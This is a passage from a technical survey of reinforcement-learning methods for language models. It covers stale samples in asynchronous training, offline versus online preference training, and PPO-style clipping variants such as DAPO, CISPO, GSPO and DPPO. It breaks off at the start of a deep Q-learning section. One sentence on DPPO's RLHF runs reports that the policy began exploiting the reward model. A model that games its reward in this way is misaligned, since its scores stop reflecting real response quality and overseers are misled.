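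Li and colleagues later varied the maximum delay while training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on maths problems. They used GRPO's advantages and a PPO-style clip, but no further correction for stale samples. Longer delays slowed learning early in training, most clearly at a maximum of 8 updates. A delay of 8 updates is far shorter than the 256 gradient steps in OpenAI's test, but the figures are hard to compare because update sizes differ so much between the two systems.

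### Falling entropy

With longer delays, the policy can also lose variety. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths problems with GRPO. They made the samples staler by making more passes over each batch and by pausing long responses to finish them with later versions of the policy. As staleness grew, clipping acted on more tokens, and entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, fell faster. Training also became unstable and sometimes collapsed.

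They link the fall in entropy to clipping with the approximation

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \operatorname{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),\ A_t X_t\big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $X_t$ is 1 if clipping leaves the token's gradient intact and 0 if it removes it. Rewarding tokens that are already likely lowers entropy, as does penalising unlikely ones. Rewarding unlikely tokens raises it, but their ratios tend to be extreme, so clipping often removes exactly these updates. Older samples have more extreme ratios, which would explain why the problem worsens with delay.

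Xi and colleagues also found that tokens with negative advantages dominated the updates. The model wrote longer responses to hard questions and often got them wrong, so wrong answers supplied more tokens. Their method, BAPO, adjusts the clipping limits for each batch. It starts with limits of 0.6 and 1.2 and raises them until tokens with positive advantages contribute at least 40% of the policy loss, or until they reach 0.9 and 3.0. Raising the upper limit lets more unlikely tokens with positive advantages contribute, and raising the lower limit blocks more of the penalties on tokens with negative advantages.

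BAPO did better than GRPO at every level of staleness tested. In the main results, which used the team's own fine-tuned models, it raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 59.2% to 62.5% at 7 billion parameters and from 78.8% to 80.0% at 32 billion. Each gain is about one exam question or less. The change in entropy is more informative, because it shows that stale data can harm a run through the updates that clipping removes as well as those it allows.

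### Smaller steps when the weights are uneven

Huang and colleagues focus on variance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with samples up to 10 updates old. Even with full importance weights capped at 8, the effective sample size fell sharply. The KL divergence between the sampling and training policies then jumped, and accuracy dropped.

Their method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), keeps the capped weights and makes two further changes. It multiplies the learning rate by

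$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS share of the current batch}}{\text{ESS share with fresh samples}}},$$

where the share is the effective sample size divided by the batch size. If this share falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the learning rate falls to a third. The square root comes from a common rule for choosing learning rates, according to which a batch four times as large allows a step twice as large.

VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from the rewards. For response $i$, let $R_i$ be its reward and $g_i$ the gradient of its log-probability. The baseline is then

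$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert g_i \rVert^2}.$$

This is an average reward that counts a response more if it has a large weight and a large gradient, because these responses contribute most of the noise. If all the weights and gradient sizes are equal, it becomes the ordinary group average. Computing it made each training step about 19% slower.

Huang and colleagues compared VCPO with synchronous training on three tasks. These included Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle) and AIME, where the model could call external tools.

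| Task | Training | Maximum delay | Accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Synchronous | 0 | 38.4% | 143.2 |
| Countdown | VCPO | 10 | 41.9% | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | Synchronous | 0 | 72.0% | 134.4 |
| MATH-500 | VCPO | 10 | 71.6% | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Synchronous | 0 | 26.7% | 420.2 |
| AIME 2025 | VCPO | 2 | 27.8% | 168.9 |

VCPO roughly matched the accuracy of synchronous training in each case and used much less compute. On AIME it used 2.5 times fewer GPU-hours, partly because it stopped after 220 steps instead of 300. Per step, it used about 1.8 times fewer.

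The paper also reports that VCPO trained stably with delays of up to 128 updates, while most other corrections failed at 12, but these results come from different experiments. The failures at 12 were on GSM8K with Qwen2-1.5B, where training with truncation or masking eventually collapsed and GSPO did not reliably prevent a collapse, while VCPO stayed stable. The run at 128 used the larger Qwen2.5-7B. If larger models tolerate old samples better, as Noukhovitch and colleagues found, part of the difference may be due to size. The 128-update delay was a stress test, since delays beyond 10 brought no further gain in speed.

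It is less certain that variance causes the collapse. A policy that moves far from the sampling policy has very uneven weights by definition, so a falling effective sample size could be an early symptom of collapse rather than its cause. VCPO provides better evidence that variance is the cause, because reducing the learning rate prevented collapse. But a lower learning rate also keeps the policy closer to the sampling policy, much as a trust region would.

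### Tighter clipping for stale tokens

A batch's delay is a poor predictor of how far any one token's ratio is from 1. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, most ratios stayed close to 1, but policy updates, rounding or expert routing moved a small number far from it. Their staleness-adaptive trust region (SAT) therefore tightens the clip only for the tokens whose ratios are furthest above or below 1.

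SAT takes the absolute log-ratio of each token, $|\log r_t|$, and finds the value $q$ that 90% of the batch does not exceed. For tokens above $q$, it multiplies the clipping range $\epsilon$ by

$$\frac{1}{1 + (|\log r_t|/q)^2},$$

but only on the side towards which the ratio has moved. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$, $q = 0.05$ and a token's log-ratio is 0.1. The factor is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so the upper limit falls from 1.2 to 1.04. The token's ratio is about 1.105, so SAT stops raising its probability, whereas PPO would have continued to 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the gradient that pulls the ratio back towards 1 is unaffected.

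The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 30,000 maths problems with delays of 1 and 8 training steps. These are the best AIME 2024 scores from each run:

| Method | Delay of 1 | Delay of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25% | 30.17%, then collapse |
| GSPO | 32.25% | 31.46%, then collapse |
| GSPO with SAT | 34.17% | 32.71% |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.00% | 33.13% |
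| GSPO with SAT and routing replay | 35.83% | 34.79% |

The best scores do not show how severe a collapse was. In one run with a delay of 8, accuracy peaked at about 34% and then fell to 14%. Yang and colleagues report collapse only for plain GRPO and GSPO, both after more than 400 steps. Routing replay alone was enough to avoid it, so SAT is one of several remedies. Adding SAT to routing replay raised the score by less than 2 points at either delay, or about half an exam question.

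BAPO and SAT change the clip in opposite directions for some of the same tokens. If a good but unlikely token has become 30% more likely, BAPO may raise the upper limit so the model keeps learning from it, while SAT may tighten the limit because the ratio is large. Both papers report better results than with a fixed clip. They use different models and sources of staleness, and neither compares its method with the other's, so it is unclear when old samples call for a looser clip rather than a tighter one.

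### Missing probabilities in agent training

Language-model agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as using tools or talking to customers. Their long runs often span several policy versions, which makes it hard to separate staleness from training-inference mismatch. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, argue that the two need different limits. Mismatch is a numerical error, so a token should be dropped if its ratio is too far from 1 in either direction. Staleness comes from learning, so PPO's clip, which depends on the sign of the advantage, suits it better.

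Applying both limits requires $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the probability that the training software would have assigned to the token under the old weights. The sampling software records only its own probability, $\mu_{\text{old}}$, and the old weights may be gone by the time the sample reaches the trainer.

A common workaround is to estimate $\pi_{\text{old}}$ by interpolating between $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and the current policy, $\pi_{\text{new}}$. Guan and colleagues show that this adds no new information. If the two log-probabilities are weighted equally, the estimated mismatch and staleness ratios both equal $\sqrt{r}$, where $r = \pi_{\text{new}}/\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the total ratio. An upper limit of 1.2 on the staleness ratio is then equivalent to a limit of 1.44 on $r$, so the workaround changes the width of the limits without separating mismatch from staleness.

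The trainer can recover the exact probabilities by keeping copies of old weights, running a separate model to compute them, or pausing sampling before each update. It can reduce this overhead by approximating the old policy with a moving average of recent weights. If samples are at most $W$ versions old, the average should lag by about $W/2$ versions. An exponential average with decay $\beta$ lags by $\beta/(1-\beta)$ versions, so $\beta$ should be $W/(W+2)$, or 0.6 when $W = 3$. If the limits exclude more than 10% of tokens, the method resets the average to the current weights.

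The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on simulated customer-service and delivery tasks with a maximum delay of 3 versions. Averaging the success rates over the five groups of test tasks gives:

| Source of the old probabilities | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever later version was available | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Interpolation | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Moving average | 42.6% | 46.9% |
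| Exact, from saved weights | 44.2% | 47.8% |

Exact recovery raised the average by about 5 points. The moving average achieved two thirds of that gain for the smaller model and more than four fifths for the larger one. For the larger model, it needed only 15 gigabytes of storage and 34 seconds of extra time, compared with 76 gigabytes and 150 seconds for saved weights. The samples were equally old in all four cases, so the gains came entirely from measuring the change in the policy more accurately.

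### Discarding the oldest samples

When samplers produce responses faster than the trainer can use them, the extra responses get older in a queue and don't speed up training. PACE, a method from Li and colleagues, rejects a share of the responses before training whenever the queue exceeds a target size, instead of correcting old samples.

PACE ranks responses by their waiting staleness plus a fraction of their generation staleness. The fraction is small if the updated policy still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written. Without this adjustment, PACE would tend to reject long responses, which often answer the hardest questions.

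They trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that it could solve by running code. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Method | Ordinary problems | Problems with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| PACE, ranked by age alone | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

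M2PO keeps the old samples but masks tokens until the average squared importance weight falls below a threshold. It recovered part of the lost performance, while PACE matched synchronous training on ordinary problems and beat it on problems with code. A PACE step took 28 seconds, almost as fast as a step of unfiltered asynchronous training. PACE did not change the training loss or add importance weights, so its success suggests that old samples do harm that M2PO's correction can't repair. However, PACE's filtering also changes the mix of easy and hard questions, and each score comes from the best checkpoint within 300 steps.

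### Training without fresh samples

Offline preference training takes staleness to its limit by never collecting new samples. In standard DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of response pairs, often written by other models. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

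where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the policy to it. DPO needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.2, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01. The loss improves, although the preferred response is now half as likely. The lost probability, 0.29 in total, goes to other responses, which may be worse than either. The fixed data doesn't show this, whereas PPO would sample some of those responses and score them with the reward model.

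Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) make a version of this argument in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They show that DPO can favour responses absent from its training data. In their experiments, a well-tuned PPO beat DPO on every benchmark, from dialogue to competitive programming. PPO's results depended on the tuning, especially on large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model slowly updated towards the policy.

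*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a smaller advantage for PPO over DPO, of up to 2.5 points on maths and 1.2 on general tasks, while better preference data brought gains of up to 8 points on some measures. Neither comparison isolates the effect of using more recent samples, because PPO also differs from DPO in its loss and its use of a separate reward model.

*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by using the same kind of loss with and without new samples. Online training did clearly better at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The gap remained even when the offline method trained on the same responses that an online run had generated. Neither the quality of the data nor its coverage convincingly explained the gap. The two runs differed in timing, since the online model had trained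 on each response soon after producing it.

### Freshness and its side effects

If old samples did harm only through uneven weights, falling entropy and mismatch, controlling those effects would make fresh samples unnecessary. VCPO's results at a delay of 10 and the stable run at 128 support this view. So does *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared offline DPO with online DPO and with "semi-online" versions that updated the sampling model only occasionally. On both maths and instruction-following, the semi-online versions performed about as well as fully online training, and all of them did much better than offline DPO.

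But no correction can make up for a response that is missing from the old policy's samples. Suppose the old policy wrote "Canberra" after "It is" once in 1,000 times. A batch of 500 samples that reach this point has a 61% chance of not including it. Even a correct importance weight for "Canberra" would then have nothing to multiply. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows formally that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data covers essentially every response that the policy could produce. Online methods need data that covers only the responses of policies close to the reference model, because they can check other responses during training.

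How recent the samples must be therefore depends more on how far the policy has moved than on the number of updates. Over a few small updates, the old and new policies generate nearly the same texts, and the main dangers are the side effects that these corrections address. Over a whole training run, the policy starts to generate texts, including new kinds of mistakes, that the old samples do not contain. To separate the effect of sample age from that of policy distance, an experiment would have to vary the age of the samples while keeping the distance between the policies fixed. None of these studies did so, and in all of them older samples generally also came from more distant policies.

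## Ratio clipping over a large vocabulary

PPO measures how far the policy has moved by checking whether each sampled token's probability ratio is outside the clipping range. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and most of them have tiny probabilities. The ratio of a rare token can become very large even when the policy as a whole has barely changed. Several newer methods therefore replace or loosen this test.

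### The ratio as a one-sample estimate

Total variation, the distance in the improvement bounds for language models, is half the expected value of $|r - 1|$ under the old policy. To see why, multiply and divide each term by the old probability:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\left|\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[|r - 1|\big].$$

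PPO checks whether $|r_t - 1|$ exceeds $\epsilon$ only for the token that the old policy sampled. Qi and colleagues point out that $|r_t - 1|$ is a one-sample estimate of twice the total variation between the old and new policies. The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be far off.

Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 and lowers all the others in proportion. The total variation is only 0.00099, but the token's ratio is 100. If the old policy sampled this token and it has a positive advantage, PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ stops raising its probability at 0.000012. The average of $|r - 1|$ over all tokens, weighted by their probability under the old policy, is 0.00198, twice the total variation. For the rare token, $|r - 1|$ is 99, which is 50,000 times the average.

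If an update lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, it moves 0.19 of the probability mass, nearly 200 times as much as in the first example. The ratio is 0.81, which is above the lower limit of 0.8, so PPO does not clip it. The average of $|r - 1|$ is 0.38, but 99% of samples are the common token, for which $|r - 1|$ is only 0.19.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, give the variance of the estimate:

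$$\operatorname{Var}(|r-1|) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - (2D_{\text{TV}})^2.$$

Dividing by the old probability makes the variance very large when rare tokens change. In the first example, the standard deviation is about 160 times the average. With only four equally likely actions, a ratio of 1.2 always means that 0.05 of the probability mass has moved to that action, so the ratio is a much better guide to the size of the change.

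Each rare token is unlikely, but there are so many of them that a model samples them often. Yao and colleagues found that tokens with a probability of at most 0.01 made up 7.8% of those sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues found that, for the same model with identical weights, the training and sampling software computed slightly different probabilities. The absolute differences were small, but the ratio between the two probabilities fluctuated widely for rare tokens. Because of this training-inference mismatch, rounding error alone can cause clipping to block a rare token's update.

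### A higher upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps PPO's lower limit on the probability ratio at 0.8 but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. In the team's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly until some groups of responses were nearly identical, which the paper attributes to the upper limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit, because its nominal ceiling of 1.08 is above 1. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

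The token at 0.01 can now reach only 0.0128 in one batch, but the increases compound. If its probability rises exactly to the limit each time, it reaches 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. The developers left the lower limit unchanged because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

DAPO raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B from 30% with plain GRPO to 50%. The higher clipping limit accounts for 2 of those 20 points, while a rule that filters out questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong accounts for 8. DAPO added the changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order.

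Qi and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's limits but with clipping switched off for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. When they removed only the lower limit, the model learned much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward fell, much as DAPO's developers had feared. Removing both limits worked best, so rare tokens seem to need looser limits in both directions.

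They also listed the tokens that clipping blocked most often in a larger model. The lists include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they consider important for reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because the lists also include "the" and commas and are not adjusted for how often each token occurs.

### Capped weights

Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) removes PPO's block altogether. The AI company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on its reasoning model of that name. Instead of dropping a token whose ratio is too large, CISPO caps the weight of its gradient:

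$$\min(r_t, c)\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

If CISPO caps the weight at $c = 5$, a token with a positive advantage and a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 5, whereas PPO would give it 0. As Lambert notes, no token loses its gradient. However, the cap limits only how strongly each token counts in a step. The probability of a token with a positive advantage can keep rising however far it has already moved, so CISPO has no trust region.

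### Whole-response ratios

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) tests the response as a whole. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO misuses importance weighting. The weights correct for a change of policy only when averaged over many samples, but GRPO has one sampled token from each next-token distribution. They also argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, which is the response. GSPO therefore uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

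$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/T}.$$

All $T$ tokens share this ratio, so clipping keeps or drops the whole response. Averaging keeps $s$ very close to 1, so the team set the limits to 0.9997 and 1.0004. The upper limit allows a 1,000-token response to become about 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

Zheng and colleagues designed GSPO partly for mixture-of-experts models. After a single gradient step on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts that processed a given response were different, which made individual token ratios change sharply. They expect such fluctuations to affect the probability of the whole response much less.

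GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use samples inefficiently. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested which part of GSPO helps by removing its importance weights and keeping the whole-response clip. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. Removing weights so close to 1 should change little, and the result suggests that the benefit comes from the clipping.

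Two later papers criticize GSPO for treating the response as one unit. *HISPO* (2026) notes that GSPO cannot distinguish the stages of a long chain of reasoning, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO's clipping limits often have to be so tight that they slow learning.

### A direct limit on probability mass

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps PPO's structure but changes the test for blocking a token's update. PPO blocks the update if the token's ratio has moved in the direction of the advantage and $|r_t - 1| > \epsilon$. DPPO replaces the second condition with $D > \delta$, where $D$ is the total variation or KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.

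Computing $D$ over the whole vocabulary at every position would take too much memory. DPPO's two-outcome approximation therefore treats the choice as "the sampled token" or "anything else". The total variation between these simplified distributions is

$$\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big| = \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,|r_t - 1|.$$

Limiting this quantity to $\delta$ is the same as limiting $|r_t - 1|$ to $\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the ratio can move further for rare tokens than for common ones. The approximation can underestimate the true divergence but never overestimate it, because it merges tokens and so misses any probability that moves among them. PPO's ratio misses this movement too. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. In one RLHF run, these tokens covered 99.4% of the probability at the start, rising to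 99.9%. But the detailed version did not perform noticeably better, so the larger experiments used the simple one.

The methods treat the two examples very differently. In the table, the rare token has a positive advantage and the common token has a negative one. For GSPO, the response is 1,000 tokens long and no other token's probability changes.

| Method | Rare token rising from 0.00001 to 0.001 | Common token falling from 0.99 to 0.80 |
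|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Blocked above 0.000012 | Allowed |
| DAPO | Blocked above 0.0000128 | Allowed |
| CISPO | Allowed, with a capped weight | Allowed |
| GSPO | Whole response blocked | Allowed |
| DPPO, total variation, $\delta = 0.15$ | Allowed | Blocked below 0.84 |
| DPPO, total variation, $\delta = 0.2$ | Allowed | Allowed |
| DPPO, KL, $\delta = 0.05$ | Allowed | Blocked below about 0.92 |

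GSPO therefore does not remove the ratio's bias against rare tokens. In a 1,000-token response, a single token with a ratio of 100 raises the geometric mean from 1 to 1.0046, which is more than ten times as far from 1 as the clipping limit.

The total-variation version of DPPO with $\delta = 0.2$ does not block the common-token example either. When a token's probability is falling, PPO allows it to drop by up to 20% of its old value, which is at most 0.2. DPPO allows a drop of up to 0.2 regardless of the old value, so it is never stricter than PPO in this direction. If DPPO performs better at this setting, stricter control of falling common tokens cannot be the reason.

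### A stability test on solvable problems

Qi and colleagues tested whether language models need a limit on updates even at their usual learning rates of about one millionth. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. They used each batch of 512 responses for four gradient steps.

| Method | Limit on the update | Probabilities used as the starting point | Result |
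|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | None | – | Collapse |
| CISPO, weights capped at 3 | None | – | Earlier collapse |
| MiniRL, a PPO variant | Ratio clipping | Recomputed | Collapse |
| MiniRL with capped weights | Ratio clipping | Recomputed | Earlier collapse |
| DPPO | Divergence | Sampler's | Stable, near-perfect reward |
| DPPO, KL version | Divergence | Recomputed | Collapse |

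The two methods without a trust region collapsed despite the tiny learning rate, as the mismatch between the sampling and training software grew. Capping the importance weights made things worse. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens, because they have the most extreme ratios.

Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise the policy gradient. Blocking a token only if it had a negative advantage and its probability had fallen by more than 0.5 was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was not. At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, and the reward became more erratic as their share rose. The researchers conclude that these few updates caused the collapse, perhaps because strongly penalising a token that the model considers likely damages what it has learned. Blocking the updates prevented the collapse, which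 is good evidence that they caused it, although the test used one small model.

The result supports using a trust region, but it does not favour DPPO over PPO. A token whose probability falls by at least 0.5 must have a ratio of 0.5 or less, which is below PPO's lower limit of 0.8. Ordinary clipping would therefore have blocked all of these updates if it had measured the ratio from the sampler's probabilities. Qi and colleagues also ran GRPO with that kind of clipping and do not list it among the methods that collapsed.

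### Which old probabilities to measure from

The last row of the table shows how much the starting point matters. Many training systems recompute the old probabilities with the training software and measure every change from them. This removes the training-inference mismatch from the ratio, but the samples still came from the sampler's distribution.

Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.90, the training software recomputed it as 0.75 with the same weights, and an update lowers it to 0.61. PPO allows the change if the ratio is measured from the recomputed probability (0.61/0.75 = 0.81), but blocks it if the ratio is measured from the sampler's (0.61/0.90 = 0.68). The sampler's probability is the relevant one because the improvement bound uses the distance from the policy that generated the samples. When Qi and colleagues took the stable KL version of DPPO and changed it only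 to measure from the recomputed probabilities, the mismatch between the sampler and the training software grew and training collapsed. Using the sampler's probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate saves about 25% of the training compute.

Guan and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, because their best agent runs used exact old probabilities from the training software. But their method also limits the mismatch separately. MiniRL limits only the change from the recomputed policy, not the total distance from the sampler.

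### Larger runs and RLHF

Qi and colleagues next compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using DAPO's higher upper limit. They trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five settings. Four settings used versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, and one used Qwen3-8B-Base, a dense model in which every token passes through the whole network. All methods measured changes from the sampler's probabilities.

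DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with better results in all five settings. On the mixture-of-experts base model, DPPO without routing replay outperformed the other methods with it. CISPO collapsed on that model without replay, and GRPO collapsed on a version that had already been trained to reason. GRPO's clip would have blocked the large penalties that caused trouble in the small test, so GRPO's collapse probably had another cause.

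Most of these runs used a total-variation threshold of 0.2, at which DPPO is no stricter than PPO on tokens whose probability is falling. In a separate test, thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 gave similar results. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more. The larger runs also capped DPPO's importance weights at 5, even though capping had made the small test less stable.

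The RLHF runs used a learned reward model in place of checkable answers. Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct both reached higher rewards with DPPO than with GRPO. For a Qwen3-4B run, Qi and colleagues also report scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model:

| Model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Reward at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
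| Before reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 59.4% | – |
| GRPO | 72.2% | 77.1% | 36.7 |
| DPPO | 79.9% | 80.9% | 51.3 |

DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one at step 150. The policy had started to exploit the reward model. A looser limit on rare tokens raises the reward faster without making it a more reliable measure of response quality.

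### Conflicting results for CISPO and GSPO

CISPO and GSPO did much better in their developers' own tests. MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics data and found that CISPO clearly beat DAPO and GRPO on AIME 2024, matching DAPO's score in half the steps. Zheng and colleagues report that GSPO trained stably and outperformed a tuned GRPO on mathematics and programming. Alibaba then used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. It is still in use, for example in *Glasseek* (October 2026), a recipe for training search agents.

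*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes CPPO, compares the best accuracy of each method, averaged over three years of AIME. The comparison helps to explain the disagreement over CISPO.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9% | 8.9% | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| CISPO | 28.8% | 11.9% | 29.6% | Collapse |
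| DPPO | 28.2% | 10.9% | 28.9% | 49.2% |
| CPPO | 31.9% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 54.8% |

CISPO did slightly better than DPPO on the three dense models and failed on the mixture-of-experts model. MiniMax's comparison also used a dense model, so the two sets of results agree more than they first appear to. Choosing each method's best score can also hide a later decline. Qi and colleagues saw CISPO's AIME 2025 score fall while training the same 8-billion-parameter model.

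CISPO's collapse on mixture-of-experts models is still puzzling, because both CISPO and GSPO came from organisations training large models of this kind, as Lambert notes. The size of the mismatch may explain it. The mismatch depends on the software and numerical precision, and Qi and colleagues report CISPO's collapse only for the run without routing replay. If a developer keeps the mismatch small by other means, a method without a trust region may be less likely to collapse.

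The evidence on GSPO is harder to compare with DPPO's because Qi and colleagues did not test GSPO. Zheng and colleagues, who developed GSPO, took four gradient steps on each batch, so their samples were fairly fresh. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on the same base model, GSPO collapsed with a delay of 8 training steps unless they added another safeguard. Whole-response clipping can therefore be stable under its developers' conditions but unstable with much older data.

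### Two revisions of the divergence test

Two papers from June 2026 keep DPPO's measure of change but revise how it limits the update. CPPO (cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimisation) combines the two limits described earlier. One loosens steadily over the response, from $\delta$ at the first token to $1.25\delta$ at the last, and the other limits accumulated change.

CPPO beat DPPO by 1.9 to 5.6 points in the table above, with the same measure of divergence and, for each model, the same $\delta$. The largest gain was on the 30-billion-parameter model, which also had the longest responses. Each of CPPO's two changes helped on its own in tests on Qwen3-1.7B. Assigning the same limits to positions at random worked less well than assigning them in increasing order, so the gain did not come merely from varying the limits.

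Yao and colleagues object, as Xie and colleagues did to PPO's clip, that nothing pulls a token back once it has crossed DPPO's cut-off. Their method, divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), replaces the cut-off with a smooth penalty:

$$r_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,(r_t - 1)^2.$$

This is the penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization* multiplied by the token's old probability. With this factor, the gradient shrinks to zero when the token's probability, rather than its ratio, has moved by $\delta$, and reverses beyond that point.

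DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six settings tested, including runs with low-precision 8-bit numbers. However, the paper lists $\delta = 12.5$, and a probability cannot change by more than 1. With that value in the formula, the gradient would never reverse, so it is unclear how strong the penalty was.

Their results also suggest that training does not always need a trust region. Training without one sometimes did very well, and in some settings a hard cut-off or a ratio-based limit made the results worse. But without any limit, performance dropped during training in three of the six settings, including a fall from 25% to 17% accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base. The best threshold for DPPO also varied, from 0.15 at ordinary precision to 0.6 when both sampling and training used 8-bit numbers. At 0.6, DPPO did about as well as DRPO. These comparisons are not fully independent, since Xiangxin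 Zhou co-wrote the DPPO, CPPO and DRPO papers, and Penghui Qi co-wrote the DPPO and DRPO papers.

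## How off-policy Q-learning works and why it can diverge

All the policy-gradient methods above have to keep the policy close to the one that generated the samples. Deep Q-learning instead trains a network to predict action values, using a large store of past experience, most of it from much older versions of the policy. But errors in the value estimates can reinforce one another, and in the worst case the estimates grow without limit.

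### The deep Q-learning loop

DeepMind developed the deep Q-network (DQN) to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that it outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of 49 games with the same settings throughout. The network takes in a state and outputs one value for each possible action. Write $Q$ for the network in training and $\bar{Q}$ for the target network, a copy whose weights stay frozen for a while. Training repeats the following steps:

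1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability it picks one at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives.
2. The software stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer. The transition records the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. The software draws a random minibatch of old transitions from the buffer and computes a target for each one:

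$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s', a').$$

4. The optimiser takes a gradient step that reduces the squared error $(y - Q(s,a))^2$, treating $y$ as a fixed number.
5. Every few thousand steps, the software copies the weights of $Q$ into $\bar{Q}$.

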